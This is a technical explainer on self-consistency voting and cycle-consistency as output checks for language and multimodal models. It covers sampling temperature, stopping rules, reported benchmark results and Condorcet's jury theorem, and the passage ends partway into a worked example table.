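# Self-consistency and cycle-consistency as reliability checks on language and multimodal models

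## What agreement checks are and what they can show

Self-consistency and cycle-consistency are two ways of judging an AI model's output without a correct answer to compare it with. Checking self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. Checking cycle-consistency means converting the output back into the form of the input, such as a caption back into a picture, and seeing whether the result resembles the original. Neither check needs a human marker, so both are attractive where marking is slow or expensive. Both assume that wrong outputs agree less often than right ones, which is not always true.

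Suppose a language model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount reduced its price to 40 dollars, and it answers five times, giving 50, 50, 48, 50 and 60. Self-consistency decoding returns the most common answer, 50, which has three of the five votes, an agreement rate of 60%. That answer is correct, since 80% of 50 is 40. (The 48 comes from adding 20% of 40 to the sale price, and the 60 from reading the percentage as dollars.) If the model had answered 48 all five times, the agreement rate would have been 100% and the answer wrong, so agreement alone can't distinguish a unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous right one.

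For the other check, if one model captions a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa as "a cat asleep on a red sofa", a second model that draws pictures from descriptions will draw a cat. The cycle-consistency score, which measures the similarity between the photograph and the drawing, will be low because the caption was wrong. But a true caption might also score poorly. "A dog asleep on a sofa" omits the colours, so the second model may well draw a white dog on a grey sofa. Or the caption may be perfect and the second model may draw a dog with five legs. A low score can come from the forward step (captioning) or the backward step (drawing), and we can't tell which from the score alone.

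The term "self-consistency" has a second meaning. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that a model's answers to related questions do not contradict each other. A model fails in this sense if it puts point A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but places C between A and B, even if it gives the same three answers every time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o4-mini, two of the stronger reasoning models of the time, contradicted themselves on some simple orderings. Self-consistency decoding, the subject here, concerns only repeated answers to one question. Neither kind of consistency guarantees that the answers are correct. Lin and colleagues point out that a model's answers could be perfectly coherent and still describe a world in which every country lies at the North Pole.

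### How one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one to add to the text. The simplest rule in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding gives the same text every time for the same input, so asking again gives no new information. It can also miss a better answer whose opening words are less probable. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers.

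A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the top-scoring token a 67% chance. Its chance rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens as well, either by keeping only the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (nucleus sampling). *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the voting method, used a temperature of 0.5 for two of its language models and 0.7 for the rest. Lowering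 the temperature generally makes the samples more alike without giving the model any more information, so an agreement rate means little unless the reader knows the temperature used.

Sampling becomes more useful when the model writes out its working. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a shopper who buys three pairs of shoes at 40 dollars each and two shirts at 20, with 10% off the total. The model writes that the shoes cost 120 dollars and the shirts 40, which makes 160, and then subtracts the discount of 16 to get 144. This text is called a reasoning path, or chain of thought, and a short program can extract the answer from its last line. Another sample might take 10% off each item first and also reach 144, with almost no sentences in common with the first. A majority vote would still count the two paths as agreeing, because it compares only their final answers.

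Round trips between pictures and words need two further kinds of model. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can caption a photograph or read a chart. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a description. It usually starts from random noise, so the same caption produces a different picture on each run. Chance can affect both steps of a round trip, so a single low score may be bad luck.

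### Where the two checks come from

Cycle-consistency is a much older idea than self-consistency. Human translators have long tested a translation by translating it back, and Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, note that forward-backward consistency tests had been standard in visual tracking for decades. They used the idea to train a network to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, with no matched pairs to learn from. If the network is trained only to produce convincing zebras, infinitely many mappings will do, including ones that ignore which horse went in. So they trained a second network to turn zebras back into horses, and penalised both networks whenever the round trip failed to restore the original photograph.

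Voting has a shorter history, beginning with chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. The prompt gives the model a few worked examples, and the model then writes its own reasoning path before answering. Researchers at first decoded these paths greedily. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many paths and took the most common answer, on the hypothesis that correct reasoning processes, even when they differ, agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. Earlier methods for picking out good solutions trained a separate model to rank them, which voting does not require. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) combines voting with cycle-consistency in a method for small language models. The method votes first. If no answer reaches half the votes, another model writes a question to fit each solution, and the method selects the solution whose question is closest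 to the original.

### Random and systematic error

Metrologists distinguish random error from systematic error, and the distinction applies almost unchanged to models. The JCGM, an international committee on measurement standards, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. Systematic error is the remaining component, which averaging does not remove. When someone times a race, an unsteady thumb on the stopwatch produces random error, while a stopwatch that runs slow produces systematic error that repeated timings won't correct.

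In the coat problem, the lone 60 looks like a random slip, while a model that outputs 48 every time has a systematic fault. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which repeats across samples, and variance, which changes between them. In one experiment they collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged the model's answer probabilities over groups of $E$ answers, with $E$ up to 32. Variance shrank in proportion to $1/E$, as theory predicts, but bias did not change.

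They averaged probabilities rather than counting votes, but voting has a similar limit. With enough samples, the winner is whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Hägele and colleagues also found that variance made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned for longer. Repeated sampling can therefore reduce a larger share of the error on long problems, though the most common answer may still be wrong.

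Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separate random from systematic errors question by question. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew fifteen more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all sixteen answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. This test is strict, because an error repeated in fourteen of the fifteen samples still counts as inconsistent, even though a vote would return it. On a single question, the difference between random and systematic error is a matter of degree.

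Round trips have their own form of systematic error, which occurs when both steps share a fault. Suppose a captioning model calls every wolf a husky, and the drawing model, having learned from the same mislabelled photographs, draws wolves when asked for huskies. A photograph of a wolf then produces a drawing of a wolf, so the score is high even though the caption is wrong.

### What a passed check is worth

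How much a passed check should count depends on two rates: how often correct outputs pass, and how often wrong ones do. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

An answer passes a check when it clears some threshold, such as an agreement rate of at least 80% or a cycle-consistency score above a chosen value. The likelihood ratio is familiar from medical testing, and *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the rule for applying it. The odds that an answer is correct after a pass equal the odds before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds here are the probability that the answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong.

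Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and that 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong answers pass an agreement check. Then 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones pass, so 60% of the passing answers are right, the same share as before the check. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass should not change our confidence in an answer, even though 90% of right answers pass.

If only 30% of the wrong answers pass, the check lets through 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right 82% of the time. The ratio of the two pass rates is 3, so passing raises the odds that an answer is right from 1.5 to 4.5. Failing is also informative. The check rejects 6 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so an answer that fails is right only about 18% of the time.

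The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If the questions are so hard that the model gets only 5 in 100 right, passing the same check raises the chance that an answer is correct from 5% to about 14%, so most answers that pass are still wrong. There is also little reason to expect the ratio to stay at 3 on harder questions. Habibzadeh cites a review covering 416 studies in which medical tests gave more false alarms among healthy people where the disease was more common, although medical textbooks treat a test's error rates as fixed. Similarly, a ratio measured on school arithmetic may be a poor guide to tax law. Measuring it again requires questions with known answers, which is awkward because the method's appeal is that it works without them.

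### Measures of performance

Studies of these checks often use four measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual share of right answers. For example, if answers with an agreement rate of 80% are right 65% of the time, the gap at that level is 15 percentage points. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, such as cycle-consistency scores and human ratings of the same captions.

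AUROC and rank correlation depend only on how the scores are ordered. A check that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC, but anyone who read those scores as probabilities would think each wrong answer had a 98% chance of being right.

AUROC also depends heavily on which errors are in the test. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that scores an answer by how widely the meanings of repeated samples vary. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent errors. The samples for each self-consistent error had all agreed, so the correct answers could hardly show more agreement, and a detector that uses agreement as a sign of correctness had little room to score above 0.5. On an ordinary mix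 of questions, the AUROC would fall between these two figures, depending on how many of the model's errors repeat.

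## Sampling several reasoning paths and voting on the answer

Self-consistency decoding needs one language model, one prompt and a short program that counts answers. Wang and colleagues designed it for questions with a single short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a prompt that contains a few worked examples and then the new question. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used eight examples written by hand.
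2. Sample $m$ outputs independently at a temperature above zero. Output $i$ consists of a reasoning path $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$.
3. Extract each final answer. For arithmetic, their program looked for the words "The answer is" and took the first number after them.
4. Discard the reasoning paths.
5. Return the answer that occurs most often:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

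The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if output $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$.

In one of their test questions, the model must find how far Henry travelled between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40, ignoring the second stop. One sampled path subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and reached 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also reached 25.

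### Why counting answers approximates a sum over paths

A model can reach the same answer by many paths, each with a small probability. The total probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Suppose the greedy path for Henry's trip has a 10% probability and is the only path that ends in 40, while thirty other paths, each with a 2% probability, end in 25. Greedy decoding returns 40, even though the model is six times as likely to produce 25 when sampled.

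Sampling avoids the impossible task of listing every path. Each path is drawn in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples that end in $a$ estimates $P(a \mid q)$. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as a Monte Carlo estimate, or one obtained by random sampling. Voting estimates the model's own distribution of answers at the chosen temperature.

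Weighting each vote by its path's probability counts that probability twice, because more probable paths already turn up more often. The probabilities of long texts also vary by orders of magnitude, so a single path can outweigh all the others. Wang and colleagues compared several weightings on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

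| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one path | 56.5 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 |
| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 74.1 |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9 |
| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3 |
| Average of length-normalised probabilities | 22.1 |

Length normalisation replaces the probability of the whole text with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long paths aren't penalised for their length. The normalised values were so similar across paths that adding them up gave almost the same result as counting votes. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's probabilities did not separate right solutions from wrong ones very well.

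The averages, by contrast, failed because they divide each answer's total by its number of votes, which discards the vote count. An answer from one sample can then beat an answer from thirty if its text is slightly more probable. Later weightings have also struggled to beat a plain count. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports no significant improvement in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

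### The 2022 results

Wang and colleagues tested four language models: UL2 with 20 billion parameters, LaMDA with 137 billion, GPT-3 with 175 billion, and PaLM with 540 billion. They sampled 40 outputs per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2's from 4.1% to 7.3%. The gains were mostly smaller outside arithmetic. PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and from 79.0% to 80.7% on a test of common sense.

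Wang and colleagues ran some side experiments that help explain the gain. In one, they shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, decoded greedily each time, and took a vote. That gave 19.2% on GSM8K, far below the 27.7% from 40 sampled paths, so the variety has to come from the reasoning itself. When the model wrote bare equations instead of sentences, voting added only 1.5 points, which they suggest is because short equations leave less room for different reasoning paths. Voting also made up for a bad prompt. Random numbers in the worked examples' reasoning cut LaMDA's greedy accuracy from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 paths with the same prompt reached 23.4%.

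These gains are measured against greedy decoding, and a different baseline can change their size. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports that PaLM 2-L, a later Google model, scored 85.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, 82.9% with one random sample, and 90.4% with a vote over eight samples. Voting therefore added 4.7 points over greedy decoding and 7.5 over a single sample. Most recent studies compare the vote with a single sample, which tends to make voting look better.

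### Temperature and the number of samples

Li and colleagues varied the temperature in steps of 0.1 on mathematical problems. Higher temperatures made single samples less accurate. But with enough samples for the result to settle, they made the vote more accurate, and the best temperature was often near 1.0. With fewer samples the best temperature was lower, because a high temperature spreads the votes over more answers and it takes more samples to see which one leads. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) describes a temperature above which accuracy drops quickly.

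One remedy is to adjust the temperature during sampling. Li and colleagues lower it when the two leading answers are close and raise it when one is well ahead. They tested this with 40 samples on the harder MATH problems, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Average accuracy over ten starting temperatures rose from 36.5% to 38.7%. The best accuracy at any starting temperature rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the method seems mainly to protect against a badly chosen temperature.

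How many samples a question needs depends on how close the contest is. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$ and a less likely answer $b$ with probability $p_b$, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the chance of $b$ catching or overtaking $a$ after $N$ samples is at most

$$\exp\left(-N\left(\sqrt{p_a} - \sqrt{p_b}\right)^2\right)$$

With probabilities of 60% and 20%, the bound is about 1.4% at 40 samples. With 50% and 30%, it is 36% at 40 samples and 8% at 100. These are upper limits, so the true chances are lower. The formula does not require $a$ to be correct, so extra samples can also entrench a wrong answer, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out.

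The formula also helps explain why returns diminish. Questions with a clear favourite settle within a few samples, so further samples can change the result only on close ones. Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 paths, which captured most of the gain in their tests. The last few points can take a lot of computation. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the open model Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics competition, but this took 511 extra paths per question and 100 million extra tokens.

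### Deciding which answers match

A program that compares answers character by character can miscount the votes. If five samples end in "0.5", "1/2", "50%", "2" and "2", a literal count returns 2, although three of the five answers equal one half. Most implementations therefore convert numbers to a standard form first. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives a fairly complete set of rules: group equivalent answers, exclude outputs with no readable answer, and break ties at random. Under these rules, a vote between two readable answers is no better than a single sample, because the answers either agree or tie, and a tie is broken at random.

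A language model can also match the answers. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), one model call extracts the final answer from each of six outputs, and another picks the most consistent answer, treating "2" and "two" as the same. This handles formats that no programmer anticipated, but the matching model can make mistakes.

### Stopping once the vote is settled

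Forty samples are wasteful if the first ten already agree. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced adaptive consistency, which checks after every sample whether the leader is likely to stay ahead. The rule uses only $v_1$ and $v_2$, the votes for the two most common answers so far. Let $\theta$ be the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either of these two. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely beforehand, then after the votes it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1 + 1$ and $v_2 + 1$. Sampling stops when

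$$P(\theta > 0.5 \mid v_1, v_2) > 0.95$$

or when the budget runs out.

Three matching answers give a probability of 93.75%, so sampling continues. A fourth raises it to 96.9%, and sampling stops. Votes of 8, 1 and 1 give 98.9%, while votes of 4, 4 and 2 give 50%, so the result is still undecided.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models. It cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5-turbo used about 10 samples per question instead of 40, and the weaker Vicuna-13B used about 22. The rule sometimes stops too soon. A model evenly split between two answers will give the same one four times in a row in one case out of eight, although on such a question a longer vote would be little better than choosing between the two at random.

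The savings shrink as questions get harder. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to a small Llama model with at most 16 samples. The rule cut computation by 49% on GSM8K but by only 7% on Omni-Math, where a single sample was right 11.7% of the time and the votes rarely converged on one answer. The paper's own method also uses the model's token probabilities. It accepts the first answer if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise gives confident samples more weight in the stopping rule. For Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, this increased the saving from 62.5% to 71.1% with almost the same accuracy.

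Other rules use different signs that a vote has settled. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one that stops when the last few answers all agree, and another that divides a budget among many questions according to how uncertain each one is. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and in code, and can stop early when the two agree. Because all these rules predict the outcome of a longer vote, a model that repeats the same wrong answer will satisfy them very quickly.

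### Voting on free-form text

Two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word, so a program can't count them as votes for the same thing. Code is a partial exception, because one can run the candidate programs and group those that produce the same output. For other text, Chen and colleagues proposed universal self-consistency, in which all the sampled responses go into one prompt and the model selects the most consistent one. The model's task is to find agreement rather than judge quality. A version of the prompt in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) includes the instruction "Do not pass judgement on the quality or correctness of the response."

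With eight samples, universal self-consistency almost matched an ordinary vote on tasks where both could be used. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with universal self-consistency and 90.4% with an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 67.7% of the selected answers truthful, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding.

The method's accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, perhaps because the model counts poorly over a long prompt. The most consistent answer is also not always the best one. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, the summary's word overlap with an expert's rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard measure.

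Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, avoid the long prompt by comparing responses as lists of numbers. They append six special "summary tokens" to each finished response and average the model's internal representations of those tokens to get a vector $z_i$. Training adjusts only these six tokens, so that responses with the same answer get similar vectors and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. The method then computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between each pair of responses and scores response $i$ by

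$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{0.5}\right)$$

The method selects the response with the highest score. The exponential gives close neighbours much more weight than distant ones, so the selected response tends to be inside the largest cluster rather than halfway between two clusters.

With ten samples per question, latent self-consistency added at most 0.9% to the running time, while universal self-consistency added between 7% and 18%. Latent self-consistency also chose the majority answer much more often. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, its choice belonged to the largest group of answers 94% of the time, compared with 72% for universal self-consistency.

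Choosing the majority response more often did not always give better answers, though. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B, the latent method picked a majority response 94% of the time and universal self-consistency 87% of the time. Yet 50.6% of universal self-consistency's answers were truthful, compared with 48.8% of the latent method's. Oh and Lee observe that universal self-consistency sometimes gains accuracy by choosing a better response that disagrees with the majority. In those cases the model is judging the answers as well as comparing them, regardless of its instructions.

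### What voting adds on newer models

Oh and Lee also report results for ordinary voting, where the gain shrinks as models improve. On GSM8K, ten votes raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 83.2% to 92.2%, but that of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B only from 95.9% to 96.9%, because the larger model had few errors left to correct. The gains remain large on tests that are still difficult for the model.

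| Source | Model | Test | Samples | One sample (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 78.9 | 92.9 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 51.9 | 63.3 |
| Ku | GPT-5 | LSAT | 5 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Ku | Claude Opus 4 | LSAT | 5 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Ku | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | LSAT | 5 | 63.9 | 68.9 |

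HMMT is another mathematics competition. The LSAT rows come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and none gained as much as two points. Ku concludes that their errors are deterministic and that sampling can't correct them.

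The figures for GPT-5 don't quite support that conclusion. Voting corrected 18 of its 28 wrong first answers and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. But in another run with one sample per question, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, almost as high as with voting. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from an unlucky set of first answers, and the true benefit could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7 points.

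Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting has become wasteful. Twenty samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, while using about twenty times as many tokens. Fifteen samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500. The evidence is thin, since the Flash-Lite test had only 250 questions and its gain amounts to one question. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer, which makes the method closer to universal self-consistency than to counting votes. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result could also support voting, because it removes four-fifths of the errors, which may justify using fifteen times the tokens if errors are serious enough.

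In January 2026, Mehta's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* examined whether voting also improves the reasoning behind the answers. A reasoning path is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. Mehta gave 100 GSM8K problems to four frontier models and drew 1, 5 or 20 paths at a temperature of 0.7. For each path, he also asked the model for the final number without any working. The path scored 1 if this number differed from its answer and 0 if it matched, on the grounds that the written reasoning may then have been unnecessary.

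| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 paths (%) | Average faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81, 86, 83 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. GPT-5.2 became more accurate with little change in faithfulness, while Claude Opus 4.5 became less accurate and much more faithful, which he attributes to "overthinking". The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's rise from 78% to 90% with five paths.

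There are good reasons to doubt even that. Three of the four models scored between 78% and 81% with a single path, below the 83.2% that Oh and Lee report for Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, on the same kind of problem. Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and his program took the last number in the text when it found no clearly marked answer, so an intermediate result from a response cut off halfway could have been counted as a vote. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 problems, so some data must be missing or miscounted.

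The faithfulness result is even harder to accept. Each path is sampled separately at the same temperature, without access to the others, so drawing twenty paths instead of one should change the average score per path only by chance. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 points to a fault in the experiment rather than a change in how Claude reasons.

The test is also questionable on easy problems, where a strong model may reach the right number with or without written working. Voting can't select for good reasoning because it counts only the final answers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a path in which PaLM-540B correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but used inaccurate population figures.

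### Right answers that lose the vote

A vote can fail even when some of the samples are correct. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is right, and *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures the loss as coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers. If $c$ of the $n$ samples for a question are correct, the chance that a random group of $k$ of them contains at least one correct answer is

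$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, a random group of five contains at least one correct sample 78% of the time. A vote over all ten would still return a wrong answer if three or more samples gave the same wrong answer.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a plain vote picks the wrong answer. In 99 samples, Llama 3.1 8B named Stephen King as the author of the novel *Intensity* 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. The researchers trained a small ranking program to choose between such candidates. It uses each answer's vote count relative to the leader's, how close the answer is in meaning to the others, and whether the paths that lead to it share intermediate steps. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote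 with 99, but it had no such advantage on mathematics.

Instead of taking a vote, Ku trained a program to score the reasoning, using 209 LSAT questions with official explanations, and had it choose among five samples from a small DeepSeek model. On a newer test of 77 questions, the scorer reached 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for the vote. The scorer correctly answered nine questions that the vote missed, and on each of these only one or two of the five samples had the correct answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read all the solutions and write a final one, which can draw on a correct minority.

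Without any extra training, Fu and colleagues kept only the tenth of the paths in which the model's token probabilities showed the most confidence near the end, then held a confidence-weighted vote among those. On HMMT 2025, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. The filter leaves few paths to vote, and if the model is confidently wrong, the filter removes the paths that would have outvoted the error.

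Some of the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the vote cannot be recovered, because coverage includes lucky guesses. On a test with five options per question, a program that guessed at random five times would have a coverage of 67%. The gap also tends to widen as samples accumulate, because coverage can only rise while the accuracy of the vote levels off. Unlike plain voting, the trained methods that narrow the gap need questions with known answers to learn from.

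## When a vote corrects errors and when it confirms them

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample from a model is right with probability $p$. A vote over three samples succeeds if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$P(\text{correct vote}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The factor of 3 is there because any one of the three samples could be the wrong one. The vote is right 64.8% of the time at $p = 0.6$, which is 4.8 points better than a single sample, and 35.2% of the time at $p = 0.4$, which is 4.8 points worse. Adding more samples increases both the gain and the loss. With 101 samples, the vote is right 97.9% of the time for a model that is right 60% of the time, and 2.1% of the time for a model that is right 40% of the time.

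### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785, for jurors rather than samples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions. Each juror must have the same probability of being right, and it must exceed one half. The jurors must also be independent, meaning that whether one juror is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, a larger jury (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its reliability approaches 100% as it grows. If the jurors are independent but each is right less than half the time, with the same probability, a larger jury is less likely to reach the right verdict, and its reliability approaches zero.

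Independence is the harder condition to meet. If ten jurors copy the foreman, the eleven votes carry no more information than his alone. A secret ballot prevents copying, but jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness or sat in the same stifling courtroom. Such common causes usually make jurors right or wrong together.

### More than two answers

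When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001) extended Condorcet's theorem to this case in *Epistemic Democracy*, proving that the correct option is almost certain to win a large enough vote if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option. For example, if each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the correct option would almost certainly win a large enough vote, even though each voter is wrong more often than right.

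If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, with the other 10% scattered, a vote over 100 samples is right only about 14% of the time, and a vote over 400 less than 2%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that when the two leading answers are equally likely, each wins half the time however many samples we draw.

Even when the correct answer has the most support, it may need many votes to win reliably. List and Goodin calculated that a correct option with 40% support, against rivals with 35% and 25%, wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 61% with 51, 83% with 301, and 96.5% with 1,001. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound similar to the earlier one for two competing answers. Under its bound, halving the leading answer's margin over the runner-up quadruples the number of samples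 needed for the same guarantee.

### Why samples from one model share their errors

Samples from one model are independent once we fix the question, the prompt and the temperature, because each is drawn from the same distribution and earlier draws don't affect later ones. Adding samples therefore makes a vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues checked this by using a very large sample to find each question's most common answer. As they added samples to smaller votes, the share of votes that picked the same answer approached 100%.

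The samples become dependent when we look across questions without knowing which are hard for the model. A wrong answer suggests that the question is hard, so the next sample for that question is more likely to be wrong too.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyzed the same problem in juries. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror sees that hair as evidence. Even if the jurors weigh the evidence independently, an observer who knows the person is innocent and sees the first ten jurors vote to convict will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to convict too.

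Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence points to the truth. Adding jurors corrects mistakes in reading the evidence but can't improve the evidence itself. If the evidence misleads in one case in ten, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous guilty verdict from an unlimited jury makes guilt only 90% probable.

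For a language model, the prompt and the trained network correspond to the evidence, and each new sample is another reading of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two conditions that applies here. Holding all the common causes fixed makes the votes independent, but some of the fixed circumstances will mislead voters, so that they are usually wrong. A vote on a single question can therefore fail even when its samples are perfectly independent.

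### A worked example

Suppose a model takes a test with 100 questions. It answers each of the 70 easy questions correctly 80% of the time and each of the 30 hard ones correctly 30% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all wrong samples for a question give the same answer. With one sample per question, the model gets 56 easy questions and 9 hard ones right on average, a score of 65%.

| Samples in the vote | Accuracy on easy questions (%) | Accuracy on hard questions (%) | Accuracy on the whole test (%) |
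|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 65.0 |
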